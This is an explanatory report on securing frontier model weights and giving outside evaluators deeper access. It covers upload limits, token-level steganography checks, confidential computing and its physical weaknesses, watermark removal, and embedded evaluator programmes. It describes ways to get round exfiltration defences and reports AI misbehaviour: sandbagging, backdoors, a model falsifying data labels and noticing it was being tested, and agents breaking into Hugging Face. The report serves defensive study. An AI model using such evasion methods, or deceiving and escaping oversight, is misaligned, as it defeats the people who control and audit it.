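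A limit on how much data can leave works only if it covers all servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weight file. The limit also has to count bytes rather than tokens. If an interface returned one layer's activations for every token, at a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, each token would come with about 8,000 bytes. At a million tokens a minute, that would add up to a terabyte in about two hours. A developer that gives testers such deep access needs a separate, much lower limit on the number of tokens for which it returns activations.

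Popular models are harder to protect because their customers need so much output. The 800 billion tokens that Glasswing's credits could buy come to 1.6 terabytes, which is more than the file in the example. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a copy of *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, thought it reasonably likely that a leading model's normal traffic is comparable in size to its weights. Before launch, traffic can be far smaller. If a developer capped one evaluator's endpoint at 100,000 tokens a minute, sending the uncompressed file would take more than nine years. The developer would have to apply the cap to the machines themselves, because an attacker who controlled the server could get around a cap on the evaluator's account by using other accounts.

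Developers can tighten the cap further by shrinking legitimate answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers concisely, then compressed the result to about 3% of the original size. They also had a small model outside ask a stronger one yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits came back per problem. This recovered at least 23% of the gap between the two models on the easier tests. Most of the gain at that low end came from the small model thinking again, since it recovered 19% when it answered its own questions. Concise rewriting looks like the more dependable way to save bandwidth.

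Another defence checks whether an attacker has altered the server's choice of words to hide information in them. Language models pick each token partly at random, using a number called a seed to generate the randomness. If the developer fixes the seed, a second, trusted server can replay the request and work out which token should have come next. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested this on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On one of them, they cut the information an attacker could hide by more than 99.5%, with a false alarm rate below 1%. By their estimate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about that much data each day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

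The check cannot be perfect, because identical runs of a model sometimes differ slightly. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes an attacker who hides data only where two tokens are nearly tied, so that deliberate mismatches look like rounding errors. A defender must then combine weak evidence from many tokens. Nobody can close this channel entirely, because a server must return tokens to its customers.

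None of this protects against an insider who carries the weights out on a disk, or an intruder who sends them out of the data centre by a route the cap doesn't cover. Brown and colleagues leave the insider case out of their model.

### What a stolen login buys

A thief with a stolen login gets whatever access the account has. An ordinary customer's account gives text from a model with its safeguards on, while an evaluator's may also give token scores, raw reasoning, fine-tuning or a version that doesn't refuse. The account's rate limits still apply. At a million tokens a minute, three days of access would yield about 4.3 billion tokens, enough to be useful for distillation, although that much use should be easy to notice.

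Like the group that got into Mythos Preview, a thief with a customer's login does not get the weights and loses access when the developer cancels the login. To send the weights out as answers, the thief would also need control of the server, which a customer's login does not provide. A login belonging to someone who maintains the servers is much more dangerous. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft of credentials for computing infrastructure as a high risk and the theft of credentials that only allow queries as a medium one.

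Many stolen logins keep working because nobody closes the account when the work ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, physical security keys, and searches for dormant evaluation accounts. Automatic expiry suits evaluators particularly well because their tests have a known end date. However, the thief keeps every answer collected before the login expires, including any working attack code.

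## What changes when the weights themselves are delivered?

When a model runs on the developer's server, the developer can limit a stolen login's output, monitor its use and cancel it. The developer loses these controls when it delivers the weights, because the model then runs on the recipient's machines. No public document shows a closed frontier developer delivering the weights of an unreleased model this way. But officials testing on a classified network might need a copy, and so might a business that cannot send its data to anyone else.

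### Why a delivered copy cannot be called back

A promise to delete the weights is hard to check, because an inspector who finds no copy on one server still doesn't know whether copies remain in backups or on other servers. Ordinary work also creates more copies, such as when backup software runs, an engineer compresses the model to fit a smaller machine, or a colleague fine-tunes it.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* that even a developer's own network may hold several untracked copies, because researchers move weights to separate servers to work on them. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators' logins expire automatically, but there is no equivalent for a file on someone else's disk.

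Weights stolen from a recipient may also be easier to use than weights stolen from a developer's archive. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which might be inferred from the weights. A recipient that runs the model must already have software that implements the architecture, so a thief could take the software along with the weights.

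Once the weights are delivered, they are only as safe as the least protected machine that holds them. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes targeting extra, less secure copies, and RAND points out that thieves can use such a copy however good the rest of the security is. A developer that spends heavily on securing its own data centres gains little if an attacker can steal the weights from a customer instead.

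### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND adds for weights |
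|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Encrypt the weights as far as practical and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops, and track every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
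| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolate the machines, limit their output in hardware and use confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network or in purpose-built sealed devices |

For delivered weights, the step from SL2 to SL3 in RAND's security levels matters most, because SL3 covers insiders and SL2 does not. Mistral's Miqu model leaked through a customer's employee, and a customer that adopted every SL2 measure could still have the same kind of leak.

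SL3 is expensive for a small organisation. RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, so an evaluator with 40 employees would need more than half of them working on security. For SL4 it expects about 100 people. Some recipients could manage this, such as a large bank, which has a security department of that size. An intelligence agency may be better at keeping secrets than the developer.

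At SL3, RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights, and at SL4 it calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access. Yet the five settings RAND set out to protect include on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. These positions are easier to reconcile if the recipient can run the model on its own machine but cannot extract the weights.

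The levels are estimates, and RAND says they are not a compliance standard. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined operation by the strongest states. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible.

### What developers say about their own level

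Developers have said little in public about where they stand on this scale, and no frontier developer appears to have published an outside assessment of its RAND level. In a later report on protecting the ideas behind AI models, RAND guesses that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a wider effort to secure its models against increasingly capable attackers like those in RAND's 2024 report, but does not state which RAND security level the company has reached. The measures developers announced in 2026 offer some clues. OpenAI is encrypting Astra's checkpoints, which RAND asks for in a basic form at SL1. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, which resembles RAND's SL3 recommendation that nobody have persistent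 access. Its default block on outgoing traffic is similar in aim to RAND's output limits, though at SL4 RAND wants hardware to enforce them.

Having one of the measures a security level requires does not show that an organization meets that level, because an attacker needs only one gap. Anthropic's teams were also still catching up with their targets in early summer 2026, when partners had been using Mythos Preview for months. Most of those partners probably did not protect a file that size better than Anthropic did, and there is even less public information about their security than about Anthropic's.

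### How small the file is

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 5 bits each, takes up about 44 gigabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes a little over seven minutes.

In one example of RAND's protections for larger models, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a 44-gigabyte file would take more than 12 years to leave. The limit works because the researchers never control the server. When the weights are delivered, the recipient's administrator controls the server and can copy them to an external drive.

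Even RAND's strictest rule, at SL5, could let this 44-gigabyte file through, because it allows up to 50 gigabytes to leave the isolated network each month. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, and it warns that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It advises developers to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits per weight, and to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is.

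Frontier models probably have more than 70 billion parameters, but even a trillion parameters at 5 bits each take up 625 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Size slows a thief who has to send the file over a slow connection, but does little to slow someone with physical access to the server.

### How many copies, and how many people

RAND's advice at every level from SL2 upwards is to bring the weights together in a few places and let fewer people near them. At SL2 this means knowing where every copy is. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new full copy. RAND also suggests ceilings on the number of people with each kind of access:

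- 100 people who can run their own code on the weights, with limited output.
- 50 people who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people who can make copies.

The specialists disagreed more about how many people should have access to the weights than about most other questions. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others said such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. The limits on the number of people with access apply to a single organisation, so a developer that delivers weights to ten recipients has to add up the people at all ten, and it will usually know the names of only a few.

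Each additional holder of the weights raises the chance that a copy is lost, even if every holder is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its copy in any year. The chance that ten holders all keep their copies safe for a year is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one loss.

| Holders | Chance of at least one loss in a year | In five years |
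|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners. If each had held the weights, a loss within five years would have been almost certain under these assumptions. Deleting the weights promptly greatly reduces the risk, provided recipients do it. If ten holders each keep the file for one month, the combined chance of a loss is less than 2%.

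The recipients' risks are unlikely to be independent, though, because many organisations run the same software. RAND gives the example of WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If all ten recipients used the same program to run the model, a flaw in that program could expose all ten copies in the same week. They might also share a contractor or a cloud provider.

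Shared flaws do not necessarily make the 18% too low. If each of the ten holders really has a 2% chance of losing its copy, the chance of at least one loss cannot exceed 20%, however the losses are related. If the holders always lost their copies together, that chance would be only 2%. Ten simultaneous losses would also not be much worse than one, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

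The greater danger is that the 2% estimate is wrong for some or all of the holders. A flaw in shared software might raise each holder's risk to 10% and the chance of at least one loss to 65%. One careless recipient can also account for most of the combined risk. If nine holders each have a 2% chance of loss and the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one loss is 33%. Attackers look for the weakest holder, and one who fails to steal the file from a bank can try a smaller company that also has it.

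The recipient's country also matters. RAND mostly analysed theft by foreign states, but says weights are much harder to protect where the local intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil. A developer that delivers weights abroad takes on this risk in each country it delivers to, whatever the recipient intends.

### Running a model on a machine that cannot read it

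Encrypting the weights protects them on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside hardware-protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how this could work for AI models. Pattern Labs, which has since become Irregular, wrote it with Anthropic. One of the uses they describe is putting a model on a customer's own premises "without sharing the model with the customer". Put together with Anthropic's shorter account, the process would go roughly like this:

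1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers only the encrypted file. The key that opens it stays on a separate key server.
2. The recipient's machine starts up, and a security chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software at each stage. The hardware signs the result, which is called an attestation. It is evidence that the machine is running the expected code and has its debugging tools switched off.
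3. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the developer has approved. If they match, it releases the key to the protected environment. If someone has changed the software, it refuses.
4. The approved software decrypts the weights in protected memory, where even the machine's operating system cannot read them, and loads them for use.
5. The recipient sends questions and receives answers. RAND adds the condition that the software must have no way to output the weights or the key.

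A customer's employee with an administrator's login would find only an encrypted file on the disk. This would have made Miqu much harder to leak, because the person who posted it could not simply have copied a working model.

The key server also lets the developer keep some control it would otherwise lose on delivery. If a recipient's contract ends, the developer can refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts. A machine that is already running can continue unless the approved software has to request the key again periodically. A closed government network could not reach a key server on the internet, so it would need one inside the network, and whoever ran that server would decide when the model ran. Anthropic says it is exploring designs in which other parties check the code and manage independent key servers.

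The hardest technical part is the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. The weights have to travel from the main processor to these chips, which may be outside the protected area. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data inside their own protected memory. If an accelerator cannot do this, the developer has to attach it to the protected part of the main processor and guard the link between them.

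Large models need many accelerators working together, but the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of the connections between accelerators. It also covers only the use of a finished model, and mentions training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals as possible uses for the same technology without working out how to protect weights during them. A tester who wanted to do any of these on a sealed machine would need the developer to write and approve software for it. Sealing a recipient's machine also does not help if an unprotected backup exists elsewhere.

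In Anthropic's design, which it called early work in June 2025, only a small trusted program can decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerators. That program accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed, so the rest of the system can change often without endangering the weights. Because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established, Anthropic planned to rely on its computing suppliers for the physical security of the data centre and the security of the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several users.

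That is reasonable when the supplier is a large cloud company, but not when the weights are delivered, because the recipient would then be the supplier. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a system for keeping users' data private while a model processes it, points out that whoever controls both the hardware and the software can read that data. Likewise, a recipient could read weights on its own machine unless they had protection that held up against the machine's owner.

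*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch privacy-protecting clouds of this kind by mid-2027. It presents them as an important step towards SL5, since anyone stealing the weights would have to break the same protections that guard users' questions. This is one person's forecast, and it concerns the developers' own services. A product that customers could install in their own buildings would be harder to secure.

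### What physical access can defeat

RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was worth pursuing. But RAND noted that the versions then available on accelerators had no protection against physical attack, and it made such protection a condition for using the technology at SL4.

In research published in 2025, several academic teams defeated the protections of widely used confidential computing systems by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Some of the attacks recovered the secret keys that machines use to sign their attestations. Chipmakers had generally not promised to stop someone who could open the machine and tamper with it.

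A stolen signing key undermines all the steps above, because an attacker could use it to forge an attestation for an ordinary, unprotected computer. The signature would be valid and the fingerprint correct, so the key server would release the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a service provider has to guarantee, among other things, that nobody has leaked the hardware's private key.

These attacks need time alone with the hardware. In a guarded data centre, an employee who started opening servers would attract attention, and the cloud company would have a lot to lose. A recipient that kept the machine on its own premises could work on it for months. The technology therefore protects well against network intruders and ordinary employees, but poorly against a recipient that wants to extract the weights or a spy who can get into the server room.

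To make the hardware harder to attack, RAND suggests sealed, tamperproof devices for SL5 that would store the weights and only run and fine-tune the model within fixed limits. Banks and internet companies already use similar devices to guard encryption keys, which are tiny compared with a language model. RAND says that devices for AI models still need to be developed.

### Marking each recipient's copy

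A developer that cannot stop a recipient from leaking the weights may still want to know who leaked them. It can give each recipient a slightly different copy, with a hidden mark that only the developer can read. Researchers have published ways of doing this for neural networks since 2017. Mistral said the leaked Miqu file carried a watermark, but the developers of closed frontier models do not appear to have said whether they mark copies in this way.

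In a simple scheme, the developer secretly picks a million of the model's weights and assigns each a random plus or minus sign. To write a 1, it nudges every chosen weight in the direction of its sign, by 1% of a typical weight's size. To write a 0, it nudges them all the opposite way. No single weight looks unusual, and the change is far too small to affect the model's answers noticeably.

To read the mark, the developer multiplies each of the million weights by its secret sign and adds up the results. If σ is the typical size of a weight, the total for an unmarked model is usually within about 1,000σ of zero, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out. In a marked model, each nudge adds 0.01σ to the total, or 10,000σ altogether. That is ten times the usual random total, so the mark is unmistakable. Repeating this with 32 separate groups of weights gives a 32-bit code, enough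 for more than four billion recipients, and alters less than 0.05% of the weights in a 70-billion-parameter model.

The mark survives ordinary compression because it is spread so thinly. Storing weights at 5 bits means rounding each one to one of 32 values, perhaps a quarter of σ apart. This removes the nudge from most weights but moves about one in 25 to the next value, which preserves the average nudge. The rounding errors are random with respect to the secret signs, so they shift the total by only about 70σ, which is negligible next to the mark's 10,000σ.

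Light fine-tuning should not remove the mark either, because the new training is unrelated to the mark's pattern and so should not consistently push the weights against it. To hide the mark with random noise, a thief would have to add noise several times larger than the weights themselves, which would ruin the model.

A better-informed thief can reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, so that the developer has to work out the original order before it can read the mark. The thief can also use the model to train a new one, whose weights never had the mark. Two recipients can compare their files, find the marked weights where their codes differ, and erase those marks. With random codes, about half of the 32 digits would remain and would still point to that pair, but each additional recipient who joined them would halve the number left. Published marking schemes have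 often turned out to be removable by an attacker who knows how they work.

A developer can also mark a model's behaviour by training each copy to give a particular odd reply to a secret question. This helps when the leaker offers the stolen model as an online service and nobody else can inspect the file. This kind of mark is probably less durable, because further training can change a model's replies.

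Either kind of mark identifies the leaked copy, but the developer still has to work out how it leaked. The mark might show that a file came from a certain bank, but not whether an employee posted it, a burglar took the drive or an intruder got into the network. Giving each machine its own mark would narrow the search, and so would logs of who had used each machine.

The mark does not stop the leak, and the file stays in circulation after the developer has read the mark. It may still discourage an employee who expects to be traced, and it could support a claim against a recipient that broke its contract. A foreign intelligence service has less reason to fear being traced. The developer can read a mark only in a file it has obtained or in answers from a model it can query, and a service that stole the weights for its own use would provide neither.

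## Can evaluators look inside a model without holding a copy?

They largely can. Studying a model's activations or retraining it requires a computer that holds the weights, but that computer can stay in the developer's data centre while the evaluator sends it instructions or works in the developer's office. The developer still has to decide how much outsiders may see, and developers and evaluators disagree about that.

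### What testers miss when they see only answers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators need more than the ability to query a model to audit it rigorously. In Hurel and colleagues' summary, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their assumptions bias which inputs they choose, and they may misjudge what caused an answer if they don't know how the model is built. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

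Suppose a backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it reads three particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion such sequences, so a tester with 10,000 prompts has almost no chance of finding the right one. Gradients can narrow the search because they show how sensitive an answer is to each part of the input. Tlaie and Farrell list unusual gradient patterns as a way to detect backdoors.

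Charnock and colleagues say that probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, may help to identify sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. A tester with access to activations can build a probe by recording them while the model tries hard and while it follows an instruction to hold back, then finding the weighted sum that best separates the two cases. The tester can then run the probe during the real test. It could still fail if a model that holds back without being told to has different activations from one that holds back on request.

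Testers can also change activations while the model runs. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, called a steering vector, shifts the model's behaviour in a fairly predictable direction. Steering might have helped Apollo Research, which could conclude little from GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour because its output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. A tester with access to the activations could try to suppress that suspicion and see whether the model behaved worse.

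Even token probabilities, a much shallower kind of access, make some results more precise. Apollo saw Astra falsify data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and a repeat could plausibly give anything from 10 to 25 by chance alone. When a misbehaviour depends on the choice of one token, a tester who can see the probabilities can read off its probability for a given prompt without running that prompt thousands of times. Misbehaviour that unfolds over many steps is harder to measure this way.

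Most of the evidence that deeper access helps evaluators find more comes from open models, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Closed models are probably similar enough for the same methods to work. A developer's own staff can already use these methods, so outsiders may contribute independence and fresh ideas more than new techniques. Evaluators also need more time to use deeper access, and a tester with three days might not accomplish much with gradients.

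Besides the risk to the weights, Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think such a leak is unlikely and that developers can probably manage the risk. The two risks call for different precautions, though, because keeping the weights on the developer's own server doesn't stop evaluators from remembering what they have read.

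### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | When it might suit |
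|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, a version without safety training, and the ability to switch safety filters off | The developer's standing instructions to the model, topics covered in or left out of training, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the safety filters' responses | Tool and sampling settings, and details of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
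| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, retraining towards any goal, and direct access to the safety filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or launches that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. Developers have already provided parts of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of the design and known weaknesses.

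Many tests, however, are too short to meet AL1. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra, far fewer than 20 business days. For many evaluators, a few more weeks with the access they already have might be more useful than white-box access.

Even at AL3, the tester could do everything in the table on the developer's own machines.

### RUSI's risk ratings

Hurel and colleagues tried to rate how dangerous each kind of access is. Their Access–Risk Matrix is based on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and separate consultations. These involved 39 experts in total, from evaluators, governments, civil society and frontier developers. Google supported the project, but the authors say their views don't necessarily represent Google's. The ratings don't cover government testers.

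A rating of "high" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access meaningfully helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means that it contributes little. The ratings that bear most on white-box testing are these:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High |
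| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Modifying the model's internals | Medium | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements based on research, reported incidents and the workshops. The authors call them indicative and open to revision, and accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix contains no probabilities, so two medium ratings need not mean equal danger.

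The theft column is also a poor guide to weight exposure in the strict sense. Queries get a medium rating mainly because Hurel and colleagues count distillation as theft. Reading internals gets a high rating partly because the category covers reading both activations and the weights themselves. The matrix therefore gives the same rating to a tester who receives only a few activations through a filtered interface and one who can open the weight files. Developers who used it to decide on white-box access could easily refuse the first tester because of the danger posed by the second.

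### Running the tester's code on the developer's servers

Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets a tester run any process on a model indirectly, without copying its parameters. A developer could set this up as follows:

1. The tester writes a program, such as a probe for sandbagging, and tries it out on an open model.
2. The tester sends the program to the developer, whose server runs it beside the model in an isolated environment.
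3. A filter checks the type and size of the results.
4. The tester receives whatever the filter lets through.

Nearly every test described above could run this way, including retraining the model towards a goal the tester chooses. Open-ended exploration would be harder, because researchers often decide what to try next by looking at raw numbers, and the filter might not release them.

The filter matters because the tester's program runs next to the weights, and a malicious program could copy them into its results. If a probe scores 10,000 prompts and returns one 4-byte number for each, the results take up 40 kilobytes. At that rate, a thief would need more than a million such tests to extract the 44-gigabyte file of a compressed 70-billion-parameter model. If the tester instead asks for the raw activations of one layer, at 1,000 tokens per prompt, 4,096 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number,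 the results take up about 82 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of the model file. A developer can therefore let testers compute with everything inside the model while releasing very little, but releasing activations in bulk would undo much of that protection.

Someone has to build this system, review the programs and monitor the system as it runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may have few people with the right experience, and that those people may have little time to spare. They suggest appointing one staff member to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so that developers and evaluators spend less time negotiating terms.

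Remote testing has drawbacks for the evaluator too. The developer can see the tests, which is a serious problem for a government with secret questions, and could train its next model to do well on them. The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer intends to launch.

Developers have already provided some of this access. Charnock and colleagues cite supervised fine-tuning on testers' own data, partial control over how a model picks its tokens, and token probabilities. But they wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

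### Enclaves and proofs

A secure enclave could hide the tests from the developer as well as the weights from the tester. In the confidential computing setup described earlier, the evaluator would also load encrypted questions alongside the developer's encrypted weights, and the approved program would release only the result. Both sides have to inspect the program first, because a program that printed its inputs would reveal the weights, the questions or both.

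An enclave can run any test that the two sides agree on in advance, including white-box tests. The test can leak whatever its result reveals, plus anything an attacker can extract by tampering with the hardware. Tampering is a risk to whichever side doesn't own the machine. If the enclave is in the developer's data centre, the weights are about as safe as before, but the evaluator's questions are at risk from the developer.

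A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, run an agreed test, and prove that the model with that fingerprint got the reported score. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything about the weights beyond the score.

This would let the evaluator check a claim but not explore the model. It could show that the score belongs to the version the developer later launched, which a remote tester otherwise has to take on trust. Somebody has to specify the calculation beforehand, so it would not help find a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

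Charnock and colleagues think that both technologies could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information, but that they probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time. Even so, Charnock and colleagues count enclaves among the existing safeguards that make AL2 feasible, so they seem to consider the technology usable for lighter work.

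Without such tools, an outsider depends on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommended the lowest level, which they called the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI.

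### Working at the developer's offices

In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluations as the preferred format but currently unfeasible. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was hosting one.

On-site testers can in principle do anything the developer's own researchers can. They can also learn things from staff that an interface wouldn't show them. However, they could reveal what they remember after they leave, and few people can take part because the developer has to provide desks, equipment and often escorts.

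Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises", which were sensible precautions against anyone taking files out. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and let OpenAI redact sensitive information, which they could not then disclose. The review covered code, documents and monitoring, so it showed that outsiders can work safely inside a developer but didn't test white-box methods.

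A lack of time can also limit on-site work. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. They had two days at first and six in total, Mother Jones reported. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

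That experience casts doubt on one of Brundage and colleagues' ideas for protecting secrets, which is to have an AI system summarise information too sensitive for auditors to read. A summary that was wrong or left out the crucial detail would mislead the auditors, who could not check it. For now, it seems safer to folltheir other suggestion and show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

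### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as a first step. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators, with "employee-like access".

The idea built on earlier arrangements. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR learned much that the public did not, but it depended on what Anthropic chose to share.

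Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the new arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

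Anthropic withholds the model's architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Perhaps for the same reason, the six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

The exclusion also suggests that METR's staff cannot open the weight files. Anyone who can open them can see how many tables of numbers the model has and how large each is, which reveals much of the architecture. If Anthropic applies its rule consistently, METR has something close to an employee's view of the company without white-box access to the model.

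METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It is unclear how much the embedded team contributed to either. The first came out five days after the announcement, so it may have relied mainly on material Anthropic had shared earlier.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

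### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert their own training or the company's controls. It will look at training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI, and at whether their written reasoning would reveal such attempts.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
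- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, using its tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Goodfire's assignment comes closest to white-box testing of a closed frontier model by outsiders, and it goes beyond the practice Charnock and colleagues described in January. Interpretability tools generally need at least a model's activations. Goodfire will work at OpenAI, so no copy of the weights needs to leave. It is less clear that the test is independent, because ITPro reported that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, found Goodfire's terms the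 vaguest of the four.

OpenAI's critics mostly complain about access to people and information. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

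In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but argued that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. His criticism is fair on the terms announced so far. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how much its conclusions cover.

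Anthropic lets METR see much of how the company works but withholds the design of its models. OpenAI offers checkpoints, source code and training data for particular tasks but restricts whom the assessors can talk to. An evaluator would probably prefer Anthropic's terms when looking for a cover-up and OpenAI's when looking for a hidden ability.

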